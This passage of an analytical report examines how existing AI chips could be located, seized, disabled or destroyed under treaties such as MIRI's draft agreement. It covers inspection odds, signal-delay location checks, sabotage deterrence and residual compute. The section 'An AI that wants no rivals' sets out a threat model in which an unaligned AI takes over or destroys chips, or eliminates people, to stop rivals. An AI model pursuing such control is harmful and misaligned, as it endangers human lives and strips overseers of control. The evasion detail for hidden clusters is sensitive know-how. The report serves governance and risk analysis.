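Parshall applies this to a secret training run that takes up to two years. Training a model with 10^26 arithmetic operations would take 131 groups of 16 H100s. To have a 95% chance of finding one of the groups, inspectors would have to visit about 2.3% of the 235,000 sites, or about 2,650 a year. The US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

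| Operations in the training run | Groups of 16 H100s | Inspections a year | Groups of 2,048 H100s | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 1 | 329 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 1 | 329 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 12 | 77 |

Larger projects are easier to catch because they need more hiding places. The figures assume that inspectors always recognize hidden chips when they visit, and that the developer can give each chip as much memory as it needs. They also assume that groups occupy hosts of any suitable size. If small groups were only in much larger hosts, the number of inspections would rise to about 6,700 a year in the middle row and about 40,000 in the top row.

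These are the odds of finding one group, which may be enough to expose a treaty violation. But for a 95% chance of reaching all 131 groups through random inspections, inspectors would have to visit 99.96% of the 235,000 sites, or all but about 90. Finding one group would presumably lead investigators to others, but the calculation does not cover that.

### Sales records and inspections of known sites

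Sales and customs records can cover even a single chip. However, they involve no measurements at the site, and they cannot be used to trace a chip past its first unrecorded resale. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate checks of export documents as low in effectiveness. The few major distributors supply many small resellers around the world, and documents are easy to forge. Records also produce false alarms when countries classify the same legal shipment differently, as in the trade between Malaysia and China.

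Sales records can still put a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace the owners of all but about a million of the H100e sold by the end of 2025. A cluster of a million H100s would need about 1.5 GW, so electricity limits its size more tightly than sales records do.

Inspectors can count chips and compare their serial numbers with a list, but they need to know which building to visit and what it should contain. American records show how many chips a customer has received over time, but most customers do not have to keep an inventory of what is still on site. Inspectors can also be deceived. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the defendants showed inspectors non-working copies of servers, bearing the original labels, while one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend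 checking that equipment works and, where there is doubt, using a chip's built-in cryptographic key to verify its identity.

They also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. This works well for detecting large losses. The 50,000 chips that Nvidia did not find at Megaspeed's sites were 37% of the company's imports. If they had really been in China, seven random requests would have had a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% of a company's chips were missing, the same chance would take about 300 requests. A failed request shows that a chip is missing but not where it is.

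According to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons program in the late 1980s partly because it relied at the time on inspecting declared sites.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

People who build, supply or work at a site may reveal it even when its exterior looks ordinary, so the number of people who know about it matters more than the number of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3. Both counts probably exclude the builders and technicians at the data centers. Small sites need far fewer people. Parshall estimates that a group of 16 chips needs about one repair visit a year, so one or two technicians could look after 130 groups. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice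 something unusual.

Scher and Thiergart think governments could have such human sources in place within a year. Checking a false tip usually means an interview or an inspection, which costs much less than searching thousands of buildings. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work are, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. As AI does more of AI development, fewer people may know about a project.

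The three personnel methods are part of a set of six, and the other three rely on security features in the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues consider satellite imagery only a supplement because it is too easy to evade. Most of the technical methods check how an owner uses chips that inspectors already know about. A violator would choose the activity that is hardest to detect, so even if a system monitors declared data centers perfectly, its effectiveness depends on how well it can find undeclared ones.

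### How large a site can stay hidden

Optimists argue that advanced AI needs too much hardware to hide. The United Nations briefing paper *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes large-scale computing as detectable because it uses so many physical resources. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, and suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical.

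Skeptics point out that developers may not need one large site. With a method called DiLoCo, several groups of chips each train a copy of the same model and exchange updates only occasionally, so the groups can be in different cities. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately assumes that such training will work with little loss of efficiency, and that inspectors will therefore have to cover small data centers too. It concludes that countries could not verify rules on data-center computing today, but could after about five years of serious work.

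| H100s at one site | If nobody tries to hide it | If the owner tries to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Satellite images reveal it | Hard to hide, but searchers cannot rule it out |
| 10,000 | Satellite images usually reveal it | Searchers cannot rule it out |
| 1,000 | Looks like many other buildings; aircraft and meter data help somewhat | Mainly informants and inspections |
| 16 to 100 | Meter data may reveal it if the utility cooperates | Mainly informants and inspections |

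The first two rows follow Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusions, and the last relies on Parshall's more favorable results for meter data. Investigators can find ordinary sites with at least 10,000 chips in one place, as the optimists argue, but the skeptics are right that sites with 1,000 or fewer can be missed, at least in countries where investigators cannot read the electricity meters. Between these sizes, whether a site can be found depends on how hard the owner tries to hide it and on what intelligence agencies can do, and there is little public evidence on either.

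These sizes are small compared with the world's stock. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s, which is about 0.04% of the stock in December 2026, could perform 10^27 operations in two years.

### Location verification by signal delay

Another approach is to have the chips themselves provide evidence of where they are. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometers between the chip and the server:

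maximum distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2

If a landmark server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip could be far away or the network could be busy. Network delays are therefore the main source of false alarms, in which honest owners fail the test.

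A chip's replies to several landmarks narrow down the area it could be in. Internet cables rarely run straight and delays vary, so *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative that uses past measurements to estimate the most likely location. Petrie and colleagues (2025) write in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the result is typically precise only to the level of a country, unless a landmark is very close to the chip. Country-level precision may be enough to enforce an export ban, but not to direct inspectors to a particular building.

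Mobile networks might give a tighter limit. In a simulation, *5G CATS* (2026) used a fast 5G service that cut the variation in delay to 2.6 milliseconds, equivalent to about 260 kilometers of fiber. The system rejected every reply relayed over 300 kilometers. If a chip misses a check, the system pauses it until it passes another, because permanently disabling chips after one failure would destroy honest owners' hardware.

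Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based checks as highly effective and cheap. They estimate that developing the firmware (the basic software built into a chip) would cost under $1 million and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 to $12.5 million a year. But the method works only for chips that are switched on and connected to a network, so it misses those in warehouses or in transit. A chip's owner can also manipulate the delays, and someone who takes control of a landmark can falsify its measurements.

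Chips already in use are harder to track than new ones. A manufacturer can give each new chip the necessary key and software and record its first location. Older chips need an update, which owners of smuggled chips have a strong incentive not to install. Baker and colleagues write that manufacturers can fix some security flaws with new firmware but usually cannot fix flaws in the hardware, so owners might have to replace millions of chips. A register of old chips would also have to start from incomplete ownership records.

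### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Researchers have demonstrated a basic version of the method on H100s. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers, according to Avellar and Grunewald. It will reportedly be available first for Blackwell chips. Nvidia calls the software opt-in, so it can help honest owners keep track of their hardware but cannot by itself reveal chips whose owners leave it off.

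The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of checking for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add it to the annual defense bill. It was still under negotiation on 18 November, when Rehman (2026) wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the defense bill's final text was due in December.

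The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the bill is practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

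The bill allows alternatives to signal-delay checks. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also accepts periodic audits or a certificate from an American company that controls the chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the committee's version still lets the Commerce Department choose among such options. She objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so owners could have time to move chips before a visit.

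The committee's version gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement, which would then apply to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, which has 72% of the world's AI computing power according to Epoch AI's customs estimates. It also would not cover chips already abroad unless they change hands or cross another border.

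## Seizing, disabling or destroying the chips

The options for seizing, disabling or destroying a chip depend on who has located it. A government can send officials to any data center in its territory. A coalition of states can send inspectors wherever its members agree to admit them. A hostile state has no legal right of entry but may be able to sabotage or attack a site. An unaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would have no legal powers but might have access to computers in many countries at once.

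| Actor | What it could reach | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The US government alone | The 72% of computing power on American soil | Most chips abroad, and small undeclared clusters at home |
| A coalition led by the United States and China | The 82% in those two countries, and more as others join | Chips in countries that stay out, and chips that members or their citizens hide |
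| A hostile state | Sites it has located and is able to attack | Small, unknown or well-defended sites |
| An unaligned AI | Chips connected to a network, and any that people or governments control on its behalf | Chips in storage or cut off from networks |

The percentages apply if the current stock is distributed as in Epoch AI's customs-based estimates. The 18% outside the United States and China would then be 8 or 9 million H100e.

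### Seizure, remote disabling and destruction

Seizing a chip means taking legal or physical control of it while it still works. Disabling it remotely stops it from working without anyone having to go to it, and destroying it makes it permanently useless.

| Method | Speed | Reversible? | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Days or weeks for the largest sites, years for small ones | Yes | Limited to chips that officials can find and reach |
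| Remote disabling | Almost immediate, but only after years of preparation | Usually | Limited to chips with a working lock |
| Destruction | Fast at one site, slow across thousands | No, but factories can make replacements | Limited to chips that someone can find and reach |

A cloud company can already cut off a customer, but the chips keep working. A lock built into the chip would be harder to get around, but existing chips lack a secure one. The main estimates of how long it would take to add one appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The draft treaty cites an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist covert attempts by a capable state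 to break them. Replacing old chips with secure new ones might take four more years. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting existing chips could take one or two years, but only if somebody is already tracking them.

A seizure can be reversed, so the owner can get working hardware back if the threat turns out to be a false alarm. But if the agreement behind the seizure collapses, a government holding a warehouse of seized chips could start using them within weeks.

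### One government acting under its own law

The United States could reach far more of the chips than any other single country. Its government could order owners to report their chips, switch them off or hand them over. Scher and colleagues point to the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which lets the government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation.

The bill for the 32 to 36 million H100e on American soil could be $540 to $600 billion, based on the average of about $16,600 per H100e that Nvidia's customers paid in the third quarter of 2025. The true cost would probably be lower, because older chips have lost value and Google and Amazon paid less for the chips they designed.

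A president would also need a legal basis for acting quickly. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Data center owners could bring a similar case, although Congress could pass a law giving the president that authority.

Other democracies could achieve little alone. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined seemed to have less computing power than Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana. That site had about 2% of the world's stock at the time. The paper also found no major publicly known concentrations of working AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

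### The scheme in MIRI's draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, which they describe as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a limit below what developers used for some leading models of 2025. To enforce this limit, member states would put nearly all AI chips under supervision. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work, such as running existing models.

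Members would have to declare every "covered chip cluster", defined as a set of chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as a set if they are in the same place, have fast links between them or work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit and would not have to be declared. Two servers with H200s have the same computing power, but they would have to be declared because their 2,256 gigabytes of memory exceed the limit of 1,280. A single server with eight B200s would also have to be declared, because its computing power is about 20 H100e. The draft covers other hardware that can be repurposed for AI, so 38 RTX 5090 gaming cards in one building would have to be declared too.

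Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size would need about two years to complete a prohibited training run. They calculate this from the H100's peak 8-bit rate, assuming that the chips achieve half of it:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.5) = 63 million seconds, or about 731 days

The same calculation helps explain their timetable for putting clusters under supervision, which starts with the largest:

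| Clusters above this size | Deadline | Time such a cluster needs for a prohibited run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 H100e | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 H100e | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 H100e | 2 years | 2 years |

Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a prohibited run begun on the first day. But this timetable, in an appendix, conflicts with the draft's main text, which gives members only 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster. The appendix's longer period is more realistic for small clusters, which are hard to detect.

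Sites with more than 10,000 H100e could generally stay where they are, with cameras, seals and other monitoring equipment added. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move their chips to approved facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Members would register the location, type and number of their chips, with serial numbers where available, and update this information at least every 90 days. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could report a chip as scrapped and then repair it.

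A new international body would coordinate the inspections, and the United States and China would each run their own checks. If inspectors could not determine what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let the inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

Members could also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. The draft allows at most 20 of these a year in any one country, and each would need the unanimous approval of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Even so, no member of the convention had requested a challenge inspection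 by 2025.

### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government currently wants such an agreement. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with voluntary disclosures. They expect governments to become more willing as they learn about the risks, but the draft cannot support this prediction with much evidence.

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth tracking down because the danger comes from the absolute number of unsupervised chips. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s can do the same work whether it makes up 1% of the world's computing power or 0.01%. They are replying to critics who doubt that the effort is worthwhile, since new production will soon outnumber the old chips. The argument holds as long as 10,000 H100s are enough to build something dangerous.

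Better algorithms are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. To keep the same protection, the limit of 16 H100e would have to fall to about 5 after one year, below 2 after two, and 0.6 after three, which is little more than one high-end gaming card. The draft therefore bans research that would make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues admit that this ban would be difficult to check, because a new method might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

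Another objection is that the agreement leaves too many chips in existence. A government that withdrew could seize the supervised data centers on its territory and begin a large training run almost at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that if members had destroyed the chips and dismantled the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give other countries far more time to respond. They still prefer supervision because it preserves the benefits of existing AI and because they think strict monitoring and a credible threat of enforcement would deter withdrawal.

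They also respond to the worry that supervision on this scale would help authoritarian governments. They accept that governments could misuse it, but argue that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would be worse. Whether that justifies the agreement depends on how likely one thinks such a superintelligence is.

Their claim that inspectors could quickly secure the vast majority of chips is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold most of the chips. They fitted this curve to the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which missed most of the world's AI computing power and was more likely to include large clusters than small ones. Owners' records would reveal many of the missing large sites, but the share of chips in small clusters is unknown.

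### Sabotage as a deterrent

The draft would allow members to take "Protective Actions" against a state that refused to comply, once measures such as sanctions had failed. These range from seizing chips to using military force. They would have to be proportionate and end once the threat was gone, and members could not use them as a pretext for taking territory.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could restrain states even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that learns a rival is close to building superintelligence would rather sabotage the project than let it finish, because the rival could use a controllable superintelligence to dominate other countries, and an uncontrollable one would endanger everyone.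 If the rival expects sabotage, it has less reason to start the project.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of possible responses, from cyberattacks to, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. A state might not have to carry out any of them if the threat deterred others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states reduce the danger of a wider war by stating in advance what they would do, keeping AI data centers away from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside the centers. The MIRI draft does not require data centers to be away from cities, partly because many are already near them.

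The approach has critics. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary from the think tank RAND, examines how far the nuclear analogy holds and calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that such sabotage would be self-defense. It adds that the arrangement can exist without states agreeing to it, because intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it. That is a plausible account of how states behave, but it does not show that sabotage would work.

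Critics also point out that a state can spread its computing over many places. A single successful act of sabotage stops a project if all 100,000 of its chips are at one site. If they are at 100 sites with 1,000 chips each, disabling half of the sites leaves half of the computing power, and the work takes about twice as long. The attacker also has to find the sites first, and a building with 1,000 chips can look like many others. Scher and colleagues say the agreement they propose would be much harder to enforce against small, scattered clusters, so they would ban research into training methods that work across many sites.

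Dispersing the chips weakens the threat but doesn't remove it. Training across distant sites is harder to organize, and more people would know about the project. Sabotage might also only need to cause a delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a 100-megawatt American data center one year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime, so even temporary damage is expensive. But cost alone is a weak deterrent, because a government that expected to gain world dominance might accept far larger losses.

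### War damage to data centers in 2026

The war with Iran gave the first detailed public evidence of how a large cloud company copes with military attacks on its buildings. In early March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers. According to Fortune (2026), AWS said that drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain. The company reported structural damage, power failures and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Kahn (2026) reported that the outages affected banking and payments.

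AWS warned from the start that recovery would be slow, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On 24 March, AWS confirmed another disruption in Bahrain after more drone attacks but did not say what they had damaged, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026).

The damage was worse than the first statements suggested. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reported that in mid-September AWS said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain or one in the Emirates. AWS divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) reported that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. In the Emirates, customers had permanently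 lost any data they kept only in one of the three zones. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that, according to AWS, the damage in Bahrain had affected several zones and was more than its services were designed to withstand.

Six months after the attacks, AWS was still replacing equipment and had given no date for restoring full service. But most of its customers were working again much sooner, because they had used backups or data they could still reach to move to AWS regions in other countries.

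The case is weak evidence of how many AI chips an attack destroys. AWS described damage to buildings, power supplies and data, but did not say how many accelerators were lost. AWS opened the two regions in 2019 and 2022, before the largest AI data centers existed, and the regions served many ordinary businesses. Some chips can survive in a building that no longer works, so counting damaged sites would overstate the loss of hardware.

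An attack on many countries at once would also make it harder to move work elsewhere, because the remaining data centers would not have enough room for all of it. But even if such an attack disabled all 99 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue, about half of the world's working AI computing power would remain.

### An AI that wants no rivals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Part of their case concerns rivals. Applied to hardware, the argument runs as follows:

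1. Developers train AI systems instead of programming their goals directly, so a superintelligence would probably end up with goals that nobody intended.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, materials and computing power, and with nobody able to interfere.
3. People who had built one superintelligence could build another with different goals. It would compete for the same resources and be a much more dangerous opponent than humans.
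4. With current methods, people need large numbers of AI chips to build one.
5. The first superintelligence would therefore have a reason to stop people from using those chips, whether by taking the hardware or by getting rid of the people.

The first three steps are the core of the book's argument about rivals, and the last two extend it to chips. Scher and colleagues likewise say that an AI might cause human extinction to stop people from making powerful competitors.

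The first step is the most disputed. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, which implies they think developers will probably avoid this outcome. The fourth step could stop being true if better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. An AI trying to prevent rivals would then also have to control ordinary computers, or the people who know how to use them.

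Even if all five steps are correct, they do not show that the AI would destroy the chips. The AI would run on the same hardware, and more chips would let it run more copies of itself or think faster. If it kept a chip busy with its own work, a rival could not use that chip any more than if it had been destroyed. Destroying chips would also alert people to the threat while the AI might still depend on them for electricity, repairs and new hardware. An AI that could keep control of the chips would usually do better to take them over.

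That condition matters because people with access to a building can often switch off or disconnect the machines inside it. An AI that could not prevent this might rather lose some chips than leave them where humans could use them. It would have the strongest reason to destroy chips it could not use, such as those in storage or on isolated networks, but these are also the hardest for it to reach. A sufficiently capable AI might get people or governments to collect them. It would then face the same problems as any other searcher in finding small clusters, though it might be much better at solving them.

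In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky also gave the example of a powerful, obedient AI burning all the world's GPUs to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. He used it to illustrate how much power such a task would require, and it is not evidence about what an unaligned AI would choose.

The collection scheme in the MIRI draft could create a new risk, because a system that combined a complete register of chips with a way to disable them remotely would be valuable to an AI that gained control of it. The draft would give the executive council the power to disable chips, so the system's security would matter as much as how many chips it covers.

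### Chemical weapons as a precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for collecting and destroying an entire class of hardware around the world. It took effect in 1997 and required members to destroy their declared weapons within ten years, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 26 years after the convention took effect. By then, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 metric tons from eight countries.

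Chips would take much less time to destroy than chemical weapons. Chemical weapons are toxic and often explosive, so the United States and Russia had to build special plants to destroy them safely. Undeclared weapons are a more useful comparison.

Libya joined the convention in 2004 and declared about 25 metric tons of mustard agent. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government reported artillery shells filled with mustard agent that his government had hidden. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, all of which had been destroyed by early 2016. In 2017, a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack that April. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the chemical weapons program, several times as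 many as Syria had declared.

Libya's hidden weapons came to light only after a change of government, despite years of inspections. Inspectors had verified the destruction of the weapons Libya declared, but they could not tell from this whether it had declared them all. A register of AI chips would have the same problem.

Chips differ from chemical weapons in ways that make a search both easier and harder. A hidden cluster is of little use unless it is running, which takes a steady supply of electricity. Sales records also exist for most chips. But thousands of companies, universities and other organizations own AI chips, while only eight countries declared chemical weapons. Chips also have legal uses and a high resale value, so many more people would have a reason to keep them.

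### How quickly new production would replace the chips

Even if someone destroyed every chip in December 2026, the effect would be temporary unless production also stopped. If quarterly sales had stayed at their mid-2026 level of 7.1 million H100e, replacing December's stock of about 45 million would take:

45 million ÷ 7.1 million per quarter = 6.3 quarters, or about 19 months

If sales had instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would be close to 50 million H100e. Factories would also be making more, about 14 million in the first quarter of 2027, 18 million in the second and 22 million in the third, so they would replace the whole stock in eight or nine months. Both calculations assume that the factories are undamaged and that their suppliers and customers operate as before, so they describe a nearly ideal recovery.

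The MIRI draft deals with this by extending supervision to the factories. Inspectors would follow each new chip from manufacture to installation in a declared data center. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the executive council could limit total production to prevent members from stockpiling. Sales between members would normally be allowed and exports to other countries refused. Scher and colleagues impose stricter rules on manufacturing equipment than on chips, because a chip lasts only a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones.

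Production is easier to supervise than the existing stock because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and their memory. China's growing chip industry makes supervision harder, and a coalition without China could not inspect Chinese factories. Scher and colleagues' estimate of a decade or more to rebuild applies only if the supply chain is gone along with the chips. If the factories were still running, the lost chips could be replaced in eight to nineteen months.

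## Calculating how much computing power would be left

An attempt to collect or disable every AI chip would reach some owners' chips more completely than others'. A useful estimate of the residual, meaning the part of the stock that the attempt misses, therefore treats each group of holders separately and adds up the results:

residual = Σ (group's stock × share of that stock missed)

The table shows this calculation for the end of 2025, the last date with ownership estimates. CoreWeave and xAI represent the large neoclouds. xAI is included because its parent, SpaceX, now rents out much of its hardware. Small holders are everyone else outside China, and unrecorded chips are those smuggled into China. The stocks are estimates, but the missed shares are only illustrative because nobody has measured them.

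| Holder group | Stock (H100e) | Strict search | Middling search | Lax search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | 14.2 million | 0.1%: 14,000 | 0.5%: 71,000 | 2%: 284,000 |
| CoreWeave and xAI | 1.4 million | 0.1%: 1,000 | 1%: 14,000 | 5%: 70,000 |
| Small holders | 2.64 million | 2%: 53,000 | 10%: 264,000 | 30%: 792,000 |
| Official Chinese holdings | 1.1 million | 1%: 11,000 | 5%: 55,000 | 20%: 220,000 |
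| Unrecorded chips | 0.66 million | 20%: 132,000 | 50%: 330,000 | 80%: 528,000 |
| Total missed | | 211,000 (1.1%) | 734,000 (3.7%) | 1.9 million (9.5%) |

The strict search assumes complete company records, help from every government and years of inspections. The assumption that it would miss 20% of unrecorded chips has a loose precedent in British Columbia, where a little under a fifth of the electricity theft continued after the utility's campaign against it. The other percentages are guesses.

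Small holders and unrecorded chips together had only a sixth of the world's computing power, but they make up 87% of the computing power left in the strict case and 70% in the lax one. Unrecorded chips are the largest item in the first two cases, and small holders are the largest in the third. The strict total ranges from about 145,000 to 380,000 H100e over Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggled chips, if small holders have correspondingly more or fewer chips.

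Hyperscalers add little to the remaining computing power only if their records are almost perfect. Missing 0.1% of their chips would leave about 5,600 Blackwell chips across five companies, some of them in warehouses or on trucks. If the strict search missed 1% instead, the total remaining would rise by 60%, to about 340,000 H100e.

All three cases also assume that China takes part. If it refused, its 1.76 million H100e, including smuggled chips, could not be removed, and even an otherwise strict search would miss about 9% of the world's computing power.

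Only one published estimate can be compared with these totals. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could not trace the owners of roughly one million of the 20.2 million H100e. That is about 5% of the stock, between the middling and lax cases. A search could miss more than that, because finding out who owns a chip is easier than getting hold of it.

Applying the same percentages to a stock of 47.5 million H100e, the middle of the range for December 2026, gives residuals of 0.5 million, 1.7 million and 4.5 million. This assumes that each group's share of the world's chips has not changed since 2025.

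### From chips to training runs

The amount of training that leftover chips could do depends on their number, their speed and the time available:

operations = H100e × useful operations per second × seconds

A reasonable figure for useful speed is 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which is 40% of an H100's peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic. One percent of the stock at the end of 2025 was 200,000 H100e, and 90 days is 7.8 million seconds:

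200,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 = 6 × 10^26 operations

| Residual | H100e | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the stock at the end of 2025 | 20,000 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 1% of the stock at the end of 2025 | 200,000 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 0.1% of the December 2026 stock | 47,500 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 1% of the December 2026 stock | 475,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 |

The speed used in the table is conservative. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak rate, which would make every figure in the last column about 2.5 times higher. The table also assumes that all the chips work together as well as they would in one data center, which greatly overstates what scattered chips could do.

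### How much computation current models need

Until recently, outsiders could only guess how much computation it took to train the leading models of 2026. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published some of the company's data. His paper, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these include models that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

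At the speed assumed above, about 32,000 H100e could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is 0.16% of the stock at the end of 2025 and 0.07% in December 2026. Someone willing to wait a year would need only about 8,000.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions among the strongest models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, could still have used more than 10^26. He considers the case where Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 and newer methods have since cut the requirement to a third. Even without those methods, 200,000 H100e in one place would finish a run of 3 × 10^26 in about 43 days.

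Research also needs more computing than the final training run, because developers run many smaller experiments first and some large runs fail. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats how a company allocates its computing power as a measure of progress. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100e, which could have performed 3.7 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, or 37 times as many as a run of 10^26 requires. Much of that capacity served customers, so the ratio overstates how much computing research needs.

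If developing a model takes ten times as much computation as its final training run, a group with 200,000 H100e at one site would need about 145 days to develop a model whose final run takes 10^26 operations. A group that already had a proven method could skip most of the experiments.

backslashN calls the figure bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring chips, because unmonitored chips may soon be enough for dangerous models, if they are not already. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities need. According to *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, a pause seems enforceable as long as dangerous training needs more than about 10,000 H100e, though that threshold may be higher if violators hide their sites. Ten thousand H100e would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. If models like those in Kaplan's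 data are dangerous enough to ban, a single site near that threshold could train such a model within a year.

### Whether leftover chips can work together

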